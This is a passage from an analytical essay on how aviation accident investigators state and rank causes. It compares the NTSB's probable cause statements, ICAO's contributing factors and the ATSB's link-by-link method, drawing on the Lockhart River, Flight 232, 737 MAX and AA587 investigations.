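- The operator had a history of flights above the weight limit.
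- Regulatory oversight of the operator was inadequate.
- The aircraft was about 991 pounds over its limit for the icing conditions.
- Managing the ice protection system in severe icing increased the workload before the approach.
- Airspeed fell until the aircraft stalled.

The company has moved from the lower rank to the top of the list, even though the evidence is the same. It is listed first because its problems were the oldest. ICAO says the order should be logical and usually chronological, and organizational weaknesses tend to exist long before the flight. A reader who assumes the first item is the most important will conclude that the company was mainly responsible, although no investigator decided that.

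Listing causes chronologically tends to put organizations first. This suits people who want more attention on organizations, but chronology is not a very good reason for putting them first. When the NTSB put Boeing at the top of the Alaska Airlines statement, the members had judged that it belonged there and had to defend that judgment. A chronological list would have produced much the same order automatically.

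The last line also omits the pilot, replacing "inadequate airspeed management" with "airspeed fell". This protects him very little, since everyone knows that a pilot was flying the plane, and it may lose useful information. The NTSB's phrase indicates that controlling the speed was somebody's task and that the task went wrong, which is the basis for its recommendation on training. ICAO advises describing functions that people did not perform to the level safety required, and by that standard the last line should probably mention the monitoring of airspeed.

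### Whether a list is too long to use

A list of causes and contributing factors has no natural stopping point. ICAO's manual says it is essential to present *all* of them, and the definition is so broad that there may be a great many. The NTSB listed only about ten factors in its statement on the Washington collision. An investigator who applied the probability test conscientiously could easily have listed twice as many, including the poor radio reception, the blocked transmission and the other lights that the helicopter's instructor pilot was probably looking at.

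Supporters of a list can answer that people act on a report's recommendations, not directly on the causes it gives. ICAO wants each recommendation to go to a specific addressee, usually the authority responsible for the problem, and a state that receives one has 90 days to report what it has done or is considering, or why it will do nothing. An airport can fix its drainage without knowing whether the drainage contributed more to the accident than the late use of reverse thrust did.

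This answer is strong for a case with four or five recommendations, but weaker for the Washington collision, where the FAA received 33 and presumably could not start on all of them at once. An unranked list would not help the agency decide where to begin, which is roughly what worried the state that asked in 2008 for a way to show priorities. But the NTSB's ranking may not have helped much either, since its recommendations in the Alaska Airlines case did not follow that ranking.

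Recommendations also undo some of the effect of neutral wording. In ICAO's runway example, the investigators can leave airport management out of the list of causes, but to get the drainage repaired they have to send a recommendation to the airport or its regulator, and readers can tell from it whose job the drainage was.

A list of causes and contributing factors can still be used as a longer list of culprits. That may be fairer, since a pilot listed beside an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator is less likely to take all the blame. The benefit to the organizations is less clear. ICCAIA supported "contributing factors" because it thought the term more general and less likely to suggest culprits, but a more general term also covers more parties. A manufacturer whose design made an accident slightly more likely might be left out of a strict statement of cause but would be listed under ICAO's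 definition of contributing factors.

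## The case for dropping the word "cause"

Annex 13 already lets a country list contributing factors instead of causes, and the pilots' federation, IFALPA, wants every country to do so. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that if a report has a paragraph headed "causes" or "probable causes", journalists often read only that paragraph, out of what can be hundreds of pages, and pass it on to the public. Readers then assume that a few easily avoided mistakes brought the plane down, and they blame whoever made them.

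IFALPA also objects that calling something a "cause" relies on hindsight. Pilots have to act quickly on information that may be confusing or incomplete, and the better choice is much easier to see a year later. In IFALPA's view, calling a pilot's mistake a "cause" gives it too much weight and always implies blame, especially in countries where the courts or the public demand punishment even for honest errors. IFALPA has an interest in this, since pilots are often the last people to act before a crash, but it is probably right that the word suggests blame.

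The federation gives Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay as examples of states whose investigators have never used "cause" in their final reports or, as in Australia, have stopped using it.

IFALPA predicts that people would read reports more thoroughly if no section were headed "causes". This seems optimistic, because a journalist can just as easily read only the paragraph on contributing factors. When Australian investigators reported on a 2005 crash at Lockhart River, they listed contributing factors and no causes. FlightGlobal still reported the "causal factors", starting with the captain's failure to follow procedures. Changing the word does little by itself, but the Australians have a better argument because they also changed the test that a factor has to pass.

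### How the Australian method works

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates air, sea and rail accidents. Before 1983, its aviation predecessor gave a "cause" in each report. It switched to a list of "significant factors" after a tribunal criticized it for listing only a pilot's action and omitting other causal factors. The current method dates from a redesign that began in 2004. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), by Kym Bills, then head of the agency, and the investigator Michael Walker, gives the fullest account of this method.

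The ATSB avoids "cause" mainly because of the word's legal associations, as Australia told ICAO in 2008, and partly because philosophers can't agree on what it means. Unlike the NTSB, the ATSB has no legal duty to use the word. Under Australian law, its job is to identify factors that contribute to accidents or affect safety.

Investigators work backward from the accident. They ask what the people involved did, what conditions they worked in, what precautions their organization had in place, and what weakened those precautions. Anything that raised the risk is a candidate, and investigators put each candidate through up to three tests. The ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) contain the questions for each test.

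In the test for existence, investigators ask whether a suspected factor was present. If they suspect that a ship's officer was tired, they look for direct observations, symptoms, and conditions that would have produced fatigue, such as too little sleep. They also check for anything else they would expect to find if the officer had been tired.

In the test for influence, investigators ask whether fatigue probably contributed to the accident, its severity, or another contributing factor. The answer depends mostly on whether the same thing would have happened without fatigue, whether there is a plausible mechanism, whether fatigue has been linked to this kind of mistake before, and whether something else explains the mistake better.

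If investigators can't show that the officer's tiredness influenced anything, they judge its importance by how much risk the problem poses to future voyages and whether other people could learn from it. If it isn't important, they drop it.

To assess existence and influence, ATSB investigators list every relevant piece of evidence in a table, with its strengths and weaknesses and whether it supports or opposes the proposed finding. They treat the finding as unproven until the evidence is good enough. The ATSB adopted this procedure because it thought investigators everywhere relied too much on experience and intuition, and often did their analysis while writing the report.

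The method also screens out some silly results of the but-for test. If a train leaves ten minutes late because its driver was late for work, and it then hits a bus at a crossing, the collision would not have happened without the delay. But leaving late doesn't make a train more dangerous, so the ATSB would not count the delay.

The names of the categories have changed slightly since 2008. The ATSB's current guide for readers, *Investigation report terminology*, uses "contributing factor" (formerly "contributing safety factor") for a candidate that passes the tests for existence and influence, and "other factor that increased risk" for one that investigators include only for its importance. A factor with the second label may still have played a part in the accident, because there is often too little evidence to tell.

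The ATSB separately identifies "safety issues", which are weaknesses in an organization or system that could affect future operations, whether or not they contributed to the accident. After a Boeing 747 overran a runway in Bangkok in 1999, the ATSB found that heavy rain and the airline's training for landing on wet runways had both contributed, but only the training was a safety issue. The runway's lack of grooves was also a safety issue, although it had not contributed. The ATSB considers the lack of grooves more important than the rain for preventing accidents. It therefore ranks safety issues by future risk and does not rank contributing factors by how much they contributed.

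The ATSB's 2008 account defined "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66 percent, following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale. For a short time before 2007, the threshold had been 75 percent. The current guide uses "66% or more", which makes no practical difference because investigators reach these figures by judgment, not measurement. The standard is stricter than the balance of probabilities in a civil court and looser than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It also stays the same from case to case, whereas reviewers from the research institute RAND found that the NTSB demanded more certainty in high-profile accidents.

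### The roster and the grounding

Investigators need to specify what a probability of 66 percent refers to before it means much. They can judge a factor by its connection to the accident itself (a relative-to-occurrence test) or to the next factor in the chain (a link-by-link test). The NTSB, civil courts and coroners generally use the relative-to-occurrence test. The ATSB uses the link-by-link test, so its definition of a contributing factor covers anything without which "another contributing factor" would probably not have existed.

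The ATSB explains the difference with a ship that runs aground. The shift roster left the first mate tired, the tired mate made a mistake, and the mistake put the ship aground. The table below adds one more link, from the company's planning to the roster, and gives every link a probability of 80 percent. These numbers are made up, and the links are assumed to be independent, so an error about one link doesn't make an error about another more likely.

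**Illustration: a chain in which every link is 80 percent probable**

| Factor | What it led to | Probability of that link | Probability that it led to the grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mate's mistake | The grounding | 80% | 80% |
| First mate's fatigue | The mistake | 80% | 64% |
| Shift roster | The fatigue | 80% | 51% |
| Company's roster planning | The roster | 80% | 41% |

The last column multiplies the links together. For the roster, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, and a fourth link of 0.8 lowers it to 41 percent.

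Every factor passes when each link is tested separately, because each link's 80 percent is above the 66 percent threshold. When the factors are tested against the grounding itself, the roster and the fatigue fail, and only the mate's mistake, the last thing anyone did before the ship hit the bottom, passes. A civil court, which needs just over 50 percent, would narrowly accept the roster and reject the planning.

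Real links are rarely independent. One logbook might be the main evidence for both the roster and the fatigue, so investigators would probably be right about both or wrong about both. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the probability that the roster contributed could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. The roster might also have contributed in another way, perhaps by leaving the bridge without a lookout, which would raise the figure. The ATSB's own example combines two links at 67 percent to get about 45 percent, but the ATSB points out that two links at 90 percent still give more than 80 percent. Long chains are a problem only when the links are fairly weak, as they often are when investigators try to explain why people did something.

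The ATSB concludes that the relative-to-occurrence test steers investigators toward the last actions before an accident. The changes that would prevent the most accidents are usually in organizations, several steps removed from the accident, where a connection to one particular accident is hardest to prove. Investigators also tend to stop looking once they stop finding contributing factors. If they report a weakness without calling it contributory, the organization responsible may ignore it. The ATSB says people often ask why it is looking at something that "had nothing to do with the accident".

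The ATSB's own records give this some support. From 1983, a "significant factor" was something without which the accident would not have happened, and investigators mostly applied this definition strictly. The factors they listed were typically technical faults and pilots' actions, and rarely involved organizations. The ATSB also cites an analysis of US commercial aviation accidents by Shappell and colleagues (2007), in which only a small proportion of the factors concerned an organization's precautions or management.

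Neither piece of evidence shows that the test was responsible. As the ATSB acknowledges, evidence about organizations takes longer to collect and is harder to interpret under any test. The NTSB has also put organizations first without changing its test, most clearly in the Alaska Airlines case. But in that case a short, well-documented chain led from Boeing's procedures to the missing bolts. A regulator's oversight of an airline's management is much further removed from an accident, and the ATSB is probably right that it will seldom pass the test.

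### Contributing without being necessary

Under this method, a factor can count as contributing even if it made no difference to whether the accident happened. If the probability of each of three independent links barely reaches two in three, the probability that all three hold is about 30 percent. On those numbers, the ship would probably have run aground even with a better roster.

The ATSB accepts this. For the most remote factors, it can sometimes say only that the accident "may" not have happened without them. It quotes Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, as calling such factors causes "only in a relatively weak sense". But it argues that a safety investigator has a different job from a judge. The same roster could contribute to a collision next year, so the company should fix it whether or not this accident would have happened without it.

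The sense is weaker when the standard for each link is lower. Hopkins requires only that each link be more likely than not, so the probability of a three-link chain could be little more than one in eight. Peter Ladkin, who developed another method for analyzing accidents, also assesses each link separately but requires near certainty, and the ATSB found that his analyses rarely reach an organization's management. The ATSB chose a threshold between the two so that its own analyses could reach organizations without listing factors that most people would consider trivial.

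This is a reasonable compromise if readers know which test investigators used, but most won't. Someone who reads that a roster was a "contributing factor" will probably assume that the ship would have been fine without it. ICAO's probability test deals with this better, because investigators can claim little more than that a better roster would have lowered the chance of running aground.

### The Lockhart River crash

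On May 7, 2005, a Fairchild Metro 23 on a commuter flight for a small airline, Transair, hit a hillside about 11 kilometers from the Lockhart River aerodrome in Queensland. Both pilots and all 13 passengers died. The investigation was one of the first in which the ATSB used its new method. The 500-page report (ATSB, 2007) listed contributing factors involving the pilots, the airline and the regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA).

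The ATSB found that weaknesses in CASA's oversight had helped keep it from noticing basic problems in Transair's safety management, and that those problems led, through further links, to what the crew did. It did not find that CASA caused the pilots' errors. CASA's chief executive, Bruce Byron, said he could not accept that CASA "contributed to factors that caused the accident". The ATSB thought that people like Byron were reading a finding about one link in the chain as if it were about the crash itself. But apart from the word "caused", Byron's wording was quite close to what the ATSB had found, and he seems to have understood the finding well enough and still objected.

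CASA took its objections to the inquest, and Queensland's state coroner addressed them in *Inquest into the Aircraft Crash at Lockhart River* (Barnes, 2007). CASA argued that a 66 percent threshold was too low to rely on and that the method was biased toward blaming organizations. It said this bias would distract people from the "real" cause and weaken any legitimate findings against CASA in future reports.

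Barnes rejected the claim of bias. The lead investigator had testified that the method requires investigators to consider organizational influences at the start, so that they don't miss anything, but lets them drop them if the evidence isn't there. Barnes did not believe that having to consider a possibility would overwhelm an investigator's judgment. *Defensible Analysis* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that a separate government review also found most of the criticism unwarranted.

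The ATSB points out that it left out some plausible factors. Many experts might have thought poor teamwork between the pilots contributed, but investigators did not make that finding because there was no usable cockpit voice recording. This shows that the standard does limit findings to some extent. A skeptic could reply that the factor they left out involved the pilots, while one of those they kept involved the regulator.

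Barnes thought it misconceived to apply a figure as precise as 66 percent to human behavior, and he saw no good reason to require the same certainty for every finding. Australian courts expect stronger evidence for more serious or more unlikely allegations. The ATSB replied that the figure is only a guide to what "probably" means, and that any other standard involves the same guesswork. This reply deals well with the objection about precision but less well with the one about seriousness, because a finding against a regulator is serious for the regulator, and the ATSB asks for extra caution mainly in extreme cases such as sabotage or suicide.

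The coroner's conclusions show how the relative-to-occurrence test applies to the same accident. He gave the captain primary responsibility for knowingly flying an approach that broke the rules, and also found that Transair had failed to monitor its pilots. He criticized CASA's audits but held that CASA was not to blame for the crash. He found no compelling evidence that the problems behind the crash would have been fixed if CASA had followed its own procedures, although he thought the risk "may have been reduced". The ATSB agreed with Barnes on most of the facts, but it counted CASA's oversight as a contributing factor because its test required the oversight to connect only to the next link in the chain.

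Still, a coroner can link a regulator to a crash when few causal steps separate them. Barnes thought a modern terrain warning system would probably have prevented the crash. CASA had planned to require these systems by 2001 but postponed the deadline to July 2005, and the accident happened about seven weeks before that date. Barnes could not determine whether the delay had been reasonable. The delay arguably links CASA to the crash more strongly than its audits do, and seeing that link doesn't require a special test.

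The case also fits poorly with the theory that avoiding the word "cause" makes organizations less defensive. CASA responded much as it might have to a probable cause statement, and Barnes saw enough hostility between the two agencies to recommend that the transport minister consider bringing in an outside consultant.

### How far back to look

The ATSB based its method on the work of James Reason, the psychologist behind the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an organization's defenses are like slices of cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason later worried that investigators had gone too far back in search of organizational factors. His concern is fair, because many companies have tight budgets and overworked managers and never have a crash, so finding these conditions behind one accident may not explain much about it.

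The ATSB answers that the model only suggests where to look, and that a factor still has to pass the tests. Under its rule for when to stop, investigators continue as long as they are finding significant problems that somebody could practicably fix and they still have the money. If an airline's training is poor because of a national shortage of training pilots, investigators might mention the shortage as background, but they would not normally make it a finding unless some organization could address it. Under the 2020 checklists, they also need a manager's approval before extending an investigation to another level, such as the airline's management.

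It is sensible to end the list where the useful fixes end, but this leaves out part of the explanation. A reader could easily mistake the list for a complete account of why the accident happened.

An agency can also look for organizational factors as widely as the ATSB does without giving up the word "cause". In research published in 2026, Bills, Costello and Cattani asked 12 national investigation agencies about their methods. All 12 used more than one method. Seven used methods based on Reason's work, and ten used methods based on that of Jens Rasmussen, who also looked for the origins of accidents in organizations and government.

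### "You should still have to find a cause"

Ross Mitchell, a rail engineer, and Adam Bisits, a solicitor, argued in a conference paper on Australian derailments that the ATSB uses its no-blame policy to avoid saying what caused an accident. Rail Express' *Report questions ATSB's intent* quotes Bisits as saying that not distributing blame is fine, "but you should still have to find a cause". He and Mitchell argue that rail operators want to know causes, and that the ATSB's stated aim of determining "factors" is too general to be practical.

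Their example is a 2006 accident at Geelong, in which a freight train hit a raised work platform and seriously injured the man repairing a bridge from it. A signal that should have stopped the train had been cleared well before it arrived. The investigators could not establish whether this was one person's error or a misunderstanding among several people, so they listed several factors rather than a single decisive one. Bisits thought the cleared signal was plainly the cause and that not saying so showed too little regard for railway workers.

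He has a point, because investigators can say what went wrong without knowing who made the mistake. The NTSB never learned who had opened the Alaska Airlines door plug, and it still named a probable cause. But the ATSB's method also lets investigators say what went wrong. A cleared signal that let a train into a work site would easily pass the test for influence, and investigators could list it first and explain it plainly. The complaint is about hesitant writing, which is possible in any format.

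Two readers disputed the paper in comments on the article. One, who had been at the conference, wrote that most of the audience dismissed it. The other wrote that foreign agencies work in much the same way, which is only partly right, since the NTSB must state a probable cause. Both comments are anonymous, so they are weak evidence.

The critics' concern is more serious when investigators can't explain the central event. In 2020, another aircraft, a Cessna 404, crashed at Lockhart River, killing five people. Australian Flying reports that the ATSB could not explain why the plane descended below its approach path. The coroner, Nerida Wilson, concluded that the deaths resulted from pilot error. The ATSB may have been right not to go beyond its evidence, but the public still got a one-line cause of the kind IFALPA most wants to eliminate.

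## Can an investigator say which cause mattered most?

When an accident happened only because several factors combined, each factor passes the but-for test equally well. The Air Florida crash, for example, would not have happened without both low thrust and ice on the wings. Each factor therefore accounts for the whole crash, so their shares add up to 200 percent and the crash cannot be divided between them.

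John Stuart Mill described this problem in *A System of Logic* (1843). If a man eats a dish and dies, people say that the dish killed him, although his constitution and his health that day may have been just as necessary. Mill thought the real cause was the whole set of conditions, and that nobody had a philosophical right to call any one of them the cause.

Probabilities can sometimes show which cause mattered more. If better drainage would have cut the chance of an overrun by 5 percent and a slower landing would have cut it by 90 percent, an investigator can fairly say that the speed mattered more. But investigators rarely have such figures, and the figures would not help when each factor was necessary for the accident. To name one cause anyway, an investigator needs a rule for choosing it, and the physical evidence cannot show which rule is right.

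### Five rules and one accident

People commonly choose the cause that was nearest in time, most abnormal, most blameworthy, easiest to change or most likely to recur. For the crash of United Airlines Flight 232, each of these criteria leads to a different cause.

On July 19, 1989, a DC-10 was 37,000 feet above Iowa when a titanium disk in its tail engine burst. The fragments cut hydraulic lines and left the crew with no working flight controls. They steered with the throttles of the other two engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, where a wing hit the ground and the plane broke up. According to Galison, 185 of the 296 people on board survived.

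The disk had a flaw about the size of a printed period. Nitrogen had contaminated the metal in February 1971, in the last batch the supplier melted under an older, less strict process. A crack grew from the flaw with each takeoff and landing. United checked the disk for surface cracks six times and found none, although the NTSB calculated that the crack was almost half an inch long by the last check, in February 1988.

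| Rule | Cause of the Flight 232 crash |
|---|---|
| Nearest in time | The disk burst and its fragments cut the hydraulic lines |
| Most abnormal | Nitrogen contaminated a speck of titanium in 1971 |
| Most blameworthy | United's inspection missed a crack almost half an inch long |
| Easiest to change | The plane had no safety valves to stop all the hydraulic fluid from draining |
| Most likely to recur | Designers and regulators treated the loss of all three hydraulic systems as almost impossible |

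Some of these entries are debatable. Strictly, the nearest event in time was the wing hitting the runway, but nobody would call that the cause, so investigators using even the simplest rule need a second rule for where to stop. The last entry relies on an argument by the pilots' union. The FAA expected a catastrophic failure of this kind about once in a billion, but the union pointed out that damage from outside the hydraulics had already drained most or all of the fluid on three other airliners.

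The NTSB settled on the missed crack as the probable cause, but board member Jim Burnett dissented. He thought the accident was foreseeable, if unlikely, and that Douglas, which built the plane, and the FAA should have taken reasonable steps to limit the damage from a burst engine. As evidence, he noted that engineers readily made such corrections afterward, even to planes already in service. Burnett and the majority disagreed about whose failure mattered most, though they agreed about what had happened to the disk.

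### Why abnormal things look like causes

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, describes how courts and ordinary people choose one cause among several. When people trace an event back through its causes, they tend to stop at a deliberate human act. If there isn't one, they pick whatever was abnormal. Nobody names oxygen as the cause of a house fire, because houses always contain oxygen. But if a factory keeps oxygen out of a process and a fire starts when some leaks in, people will call the leak the cause.

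What seems abnormal depends on who is asking. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, while an international food authority blames the government for not building up reserves. Accident investigators face the same difficulty with Flight 232. Someone who expects inspectors to find every crack will think the missed crack was abnormal, while someone who expects them to miss a few will be more surprised that one missed crack could disable all the controls.

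Experiments suggest this habit is quite strong. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) gave people a story in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk. The rules allow assistants, but not professors, to take pens. Later the receptionist urgently needs a pen and has none. Although both had taken one, readers were much more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem.

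This might just mean that people confuse causing something with deserving blame for it. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe tested this explanation in *Cause and Norm* (2009) with a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. People picked the red wire as the cause, although nobody thinks a wire deserves blame.

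Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation is that when people imagine how things could have gone differently, they find it easier to imagine something abnormal becoming normal than the reverse. They also think the habit is useful, because the abnormal factor is often the best place to intervene. In accidents, it is only sometimes the best place. The part of the disk that cracked rarely gave trouble, so it was fairly normal for an inspector not to look at it closely, but having a second person check it would still have been a good idea.

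Participants in these experiments read very short stories, and an investigator with a year of evidence may do better. But the results give boards reason to be careful, because a pilot who broke a rule will seem to have caused more of a crash than a manager who broke none, even if both their actions were necessary for it. A board that ranks the pilot first may think it has found the larger cause when its ranking mostly reflects who broke a rule.

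### One moment or a long history

Galison argues that accident reports combine two kinds of explanation without ever settling on one. In one, investigators trace the causes outward into design, purchasing, training and regulation, until a large part of the industry is involved. In the other, they focus on one moment, one person or one faulty part. He doesn't think investigators can get rid of the tension between the two.

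The Air Florida investigators traced the causes as far back as the nozzle on a deicing truck, but they ultimately held the captain responsible. They faulted him for not abandoning the takeoff when the first officer questioned the instruments, and for not using full power as soon as the plane began to stall.

Galison thinks the first of these charges is less clear than it looks. The airline's manual discussed abandoning a takeoff only for the failure of one engine, which pilots normally notice because the readings on the two sets of instruments differ, but on this flight the readings matched. The first officer said that something was not right, then that maybe it was, and finally "I don't know." He may simply have been unsure, though investigators and trainers read his remarks as a warning that the captain ignored.

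Blaming an accident on a single decisive moment suits almost everyone. Companies can keep the rest of their operations out of the explanation, regulators can write a rule against what went wrong, and the public can believe that the accident won't happen again. After Flight 232, each party chose a cause that lay with someone else, and each had evidence for it. General Electric blamed United's inspection and the flawed titanium, United argued that the crack might have been squeezed shut during its inspection, and the pilots' union blamed the FAA's approach to design.

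Two official agencies can also emphasize different factors in the same crash. In October 1994, an ATR 72, a French-Italian commuter plane, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, after ice built up on the wings behind the deicing equipment. The NTSB focused on how the plane behaved in ice and on what the manufacturer and the French regulator had failed to disclose. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, focused on the crew, who had flown for a long time in freezing drizzle. Each agency also criticized the other country's regulator. According to FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*, the NTSB agreed years later to revise the wording of some of its findings.

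Leaving out the word "cause" doesn't remove the problem. French investigators left it out of their report on a 1992 Airbus crash near Strasbourg, and wrote one section on the mechanisms of the accident and another on its wider context. Galison sees this as the same two explanations placed back to back. It may still be an improvement, because readers get both explanations and investigators don't have to present either one as complete.

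His argument suggests that an investigator who names one decisive cause has usually stopped the analysis there for practical or moral reasons, and should probably explain those reasons. It doesn't show that every choice of cause is equally good or that the reports are useless. He has no doubt that changes based on them have saved lives.

### The ATSB's refusal to rank

The ATSB does not rank contributing factors because it regards "most important" as a value judgment that depends on what someone wants the investigation to achieve. Investigators who favor the factors closest to the accident, or those they can connect to it most firmly, will usually rank the pilots first, while those who favor the highest level of the organization will rank the managers first. Anyone with money or a reputation at stake will prefer a rule that ranks someone else first, and will press the investigators to adopt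 it.

The 1999 Bangkok overrun led to an argument about which cause mattered most. The captain of the Boeing 747 decided to go around (break off the landing and climb away), but then canceled the decision. According to the ATSB, Young and three colleagues wrote in 2005 that canceling the go-around was the most critical event in the accident. They thought the official report gave it too little weight and that this distorted the other findings. They also pointed out that the organizational problems in the report had nothing to do with the captain's change of mind.

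The ATSB answered that the cancellation was one of five crew actions that contributed to the overrun, which probably would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. Some of the others could reasonably be called more important, though the cancellation may have been the strangest. Investigators examined the cancellation in detail but could not find out why it happened. They could trace the other four actions to working conditions, training and management, all of which could contribute to another accident. Much of the report was therefore about these factors, and the ATSB says that substantial safety improvements followed.

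This answer works well for prevention but less well for explanation, since an event does not become less important because nobody can explain it. The ATSB was also ranking the crew's actions, even if it did not call this ranking. It gave more attention to the four actions whose causes somebody could fix, which combines two of the rules in the table above, "easiest to change" and "most likely to recur".

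No investigator can entirely avoid ranking causes. A board has limited staff, and a regulator can't work on everything at once. If a board declines to say what matters most, readers will infer a ranking from what it put first and how many pages it spent on each subject. A board that ranks causes openly at least has to defend its ranking, and others can object to it.

### Ranking by future risk

The ATSB accepts that somebody has to set priorities, because investigations can otherwise produce more recommendations than anyone could act on. It therefore reserves the phrase "most important" for the safety issues with the greatest future risk.

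Suppose, using made-up numbers, that captains make a certain misjudgment once in 10 million landings, and that half of these misjudgments end in a serious overrun. Suppose also that poor training for wet runways leads to a serious overrun once in 2 million landings. In 20 million landings, the misjudgment then causes one serious overrun and the training causes ten, so the training should rank first, even if the misjudgment was the most striking event in the accident under investigation.

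This approach has a big advantage over ranking causes. Two people who will never agree on whether the captain or the airline mattered more in one crash might agree on which problem is likelier to hurt someone next year, because they can check flight data, training records and earlier incidents. There is usually no comparable evidence to show which of two necessary causes was the main one.

Estimates of future risk can still be badly wrong. The FAA's once-in-a-billion standard relied on such an estimate, and it did not prevent the crash of Flight 232. Companies can lobby over an estimate of risk just as they can over a cause. The method also does not explain why a particular plane crashed, which the families of the dead reasonably want to know. A board could explain the accident in one part of its report and rank the remaining dangers in another.

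### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

The reports on two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how differently investigators can treat similar accidents. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). In the text reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, these include an undetected calibration error and a gap in the maintenance log that left the mechanics and the next crew without information they needed. The ninth factor is that the crew could not effectively manage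 the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls. The investigators attributed this to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in flying and teamwork that instructors had noticed in training.

The chief investigator did not choose among the nine. "If one of the nine hadn't occurred, maybe the accident wouldn't have happened," he told reporters, according to Karmini and Mason in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. This is roughly the but-for test, though his "maybe" makes it tentative. Molloy took the report to mean that Boeing had been the catalyst for everything else.

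Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Ethiopia's investigators included a probable cause statement in their final report, published in late December 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the statement's opening words as "Repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", which the investigators attributed to false sensor data. Flightradar24 describes the statement as focusing solely on MCAS.

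The NTSB and the BEA objected and took the very unusual step of publishing their own comments. The NTSB (2022) said it did so because the Ethiopians had left its comments out of their report. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included too, because it believed the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the two agencies accused the Ethiopians of ignoring or suppressing information from the flight recorders. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played an even greater role than the plane's design.

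National interests may have affected both sides. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, while Boeing is an American company and the FAA had approved the aircraft's design. The BEA's objection is harder to dismiss as national interest, since France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival.

The Ethiopian investigators named the software as the probable cause and left out the pilots, although the usual worry is that such statements single out pilots for blame. Indonesia's list included both. The format did not require the Ethiopians to leave out the pilots, and they could have added them to the probable cause, as the NTSB wanted.

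MCAS is a sensible first choice under several of the rules. It was abnormal, it could be changed, and after two crashes in just over four months it was likely to cause another fatal crash. But by the time the Ethiopian report came out, Boeing and the regulators had changed the aircraft during a 20-month grounding. The remaining danger was arguably that another crew, facing several alarms at once, would lose control of a plane they could have saved. A ranking by future risk would probably have put MCAS first in 2019 and crew training first in 2022.

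### The order of two contributing factors

On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, flew into the wake of another airliner soon after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals one way and then the other, and within about seven seconds the tail fin broke off. The crash killed more than 250 people on board and five on the ground. Ladkin (2004), in *The Crash of AA587*, calculates that the fin broke at 1.93 times the maximum load its designers expected in service. The rules required it to withstand 1.5 times that load.

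The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) gives the probable cause as the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal inputs. It lists the design of the rudder system and the airline's training as contributing factors.

There was a good case against both the rudder controls and the airline's training. Ladkin reports that at the speed Flight 587 was flying, it took 22 pounds of force to move the pedals at all, but only another 10 to push them to their limit, 1.3 inches away. This made it easy to apply full rudder by accident. The airline's training program encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help level the wings after an upset, and one of its simulator exercises may have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence could do.

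The staff's draft put the training first. The Board's vice chairman, Mark Rosenker, proposed putting the rudder first, and his version passed with two of the five members, Carol Carmody and Richard Healing, voting against it. In a statement that Healing joined, attached to the report, Carmody wrote that staff had found no example of the first officer using the rudder unusually before he took the course. When a captain questioned him about his rudder use on an earlier flight, he had insisted that the course told him to do it. She added that the rudder system had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours of testing and service.

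According to Carmody, supporters of the change argued that the Board had to address the future and should therefore give the rudder more attention. She replied that the recommendations should do that, and that the probable cause should reflect what the investigation had shown about this accident. She and the majority were using different rules for writing a probable cause statement, and the Board had never settled which one to follow.

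Her evidence about the training is strong. The 16 million hours are less convincing, because a dangerous weakness can go unnoticed for a long time, as the flaw in Flight 232's disk did for more than 17 years. The NTSB also found that this rudder system had the lightest pedal forces of any airliner it had evaluated. But Carmody was probably right that a probable cause statement is a poor place to set future priorities, since readers will take it as an account of what happened.

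Both factors were in the same rank, and the Board did not explain what their order meant, but people still cared a great deal about the order. Carmody described the list as a "hierarchy", and the headline of the NTSB's press release listed the Airbus rudder before the airline's training. According to FlightGlobal, the Board's chairman, Ellen Engleman Conners, complained that the members had been "lobbied more than in any other investigation - from all sides", and that the pressure had delayed the report. The ATSB expects this kind of pressure when an agency ranks causes, although there is no evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

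The Board recommended changes to pilot training and asked the American and French regulators to look at ways of modifying the rudder system. It would presumably have made the same recommendations whichever factor it had listed first.

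## Does the statement feed lawsuits?

Companies lobby over a cause statement partly because they expect to be sued, even though American juries in damages cases are not supposed to hear the statement. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) reported experts' estimates that that year's EgyptAir crash could cost the companies involved up to $600 million. If the official cause shifted even a small part of such a sum from one company to another, it would justify a lot of lobbying.

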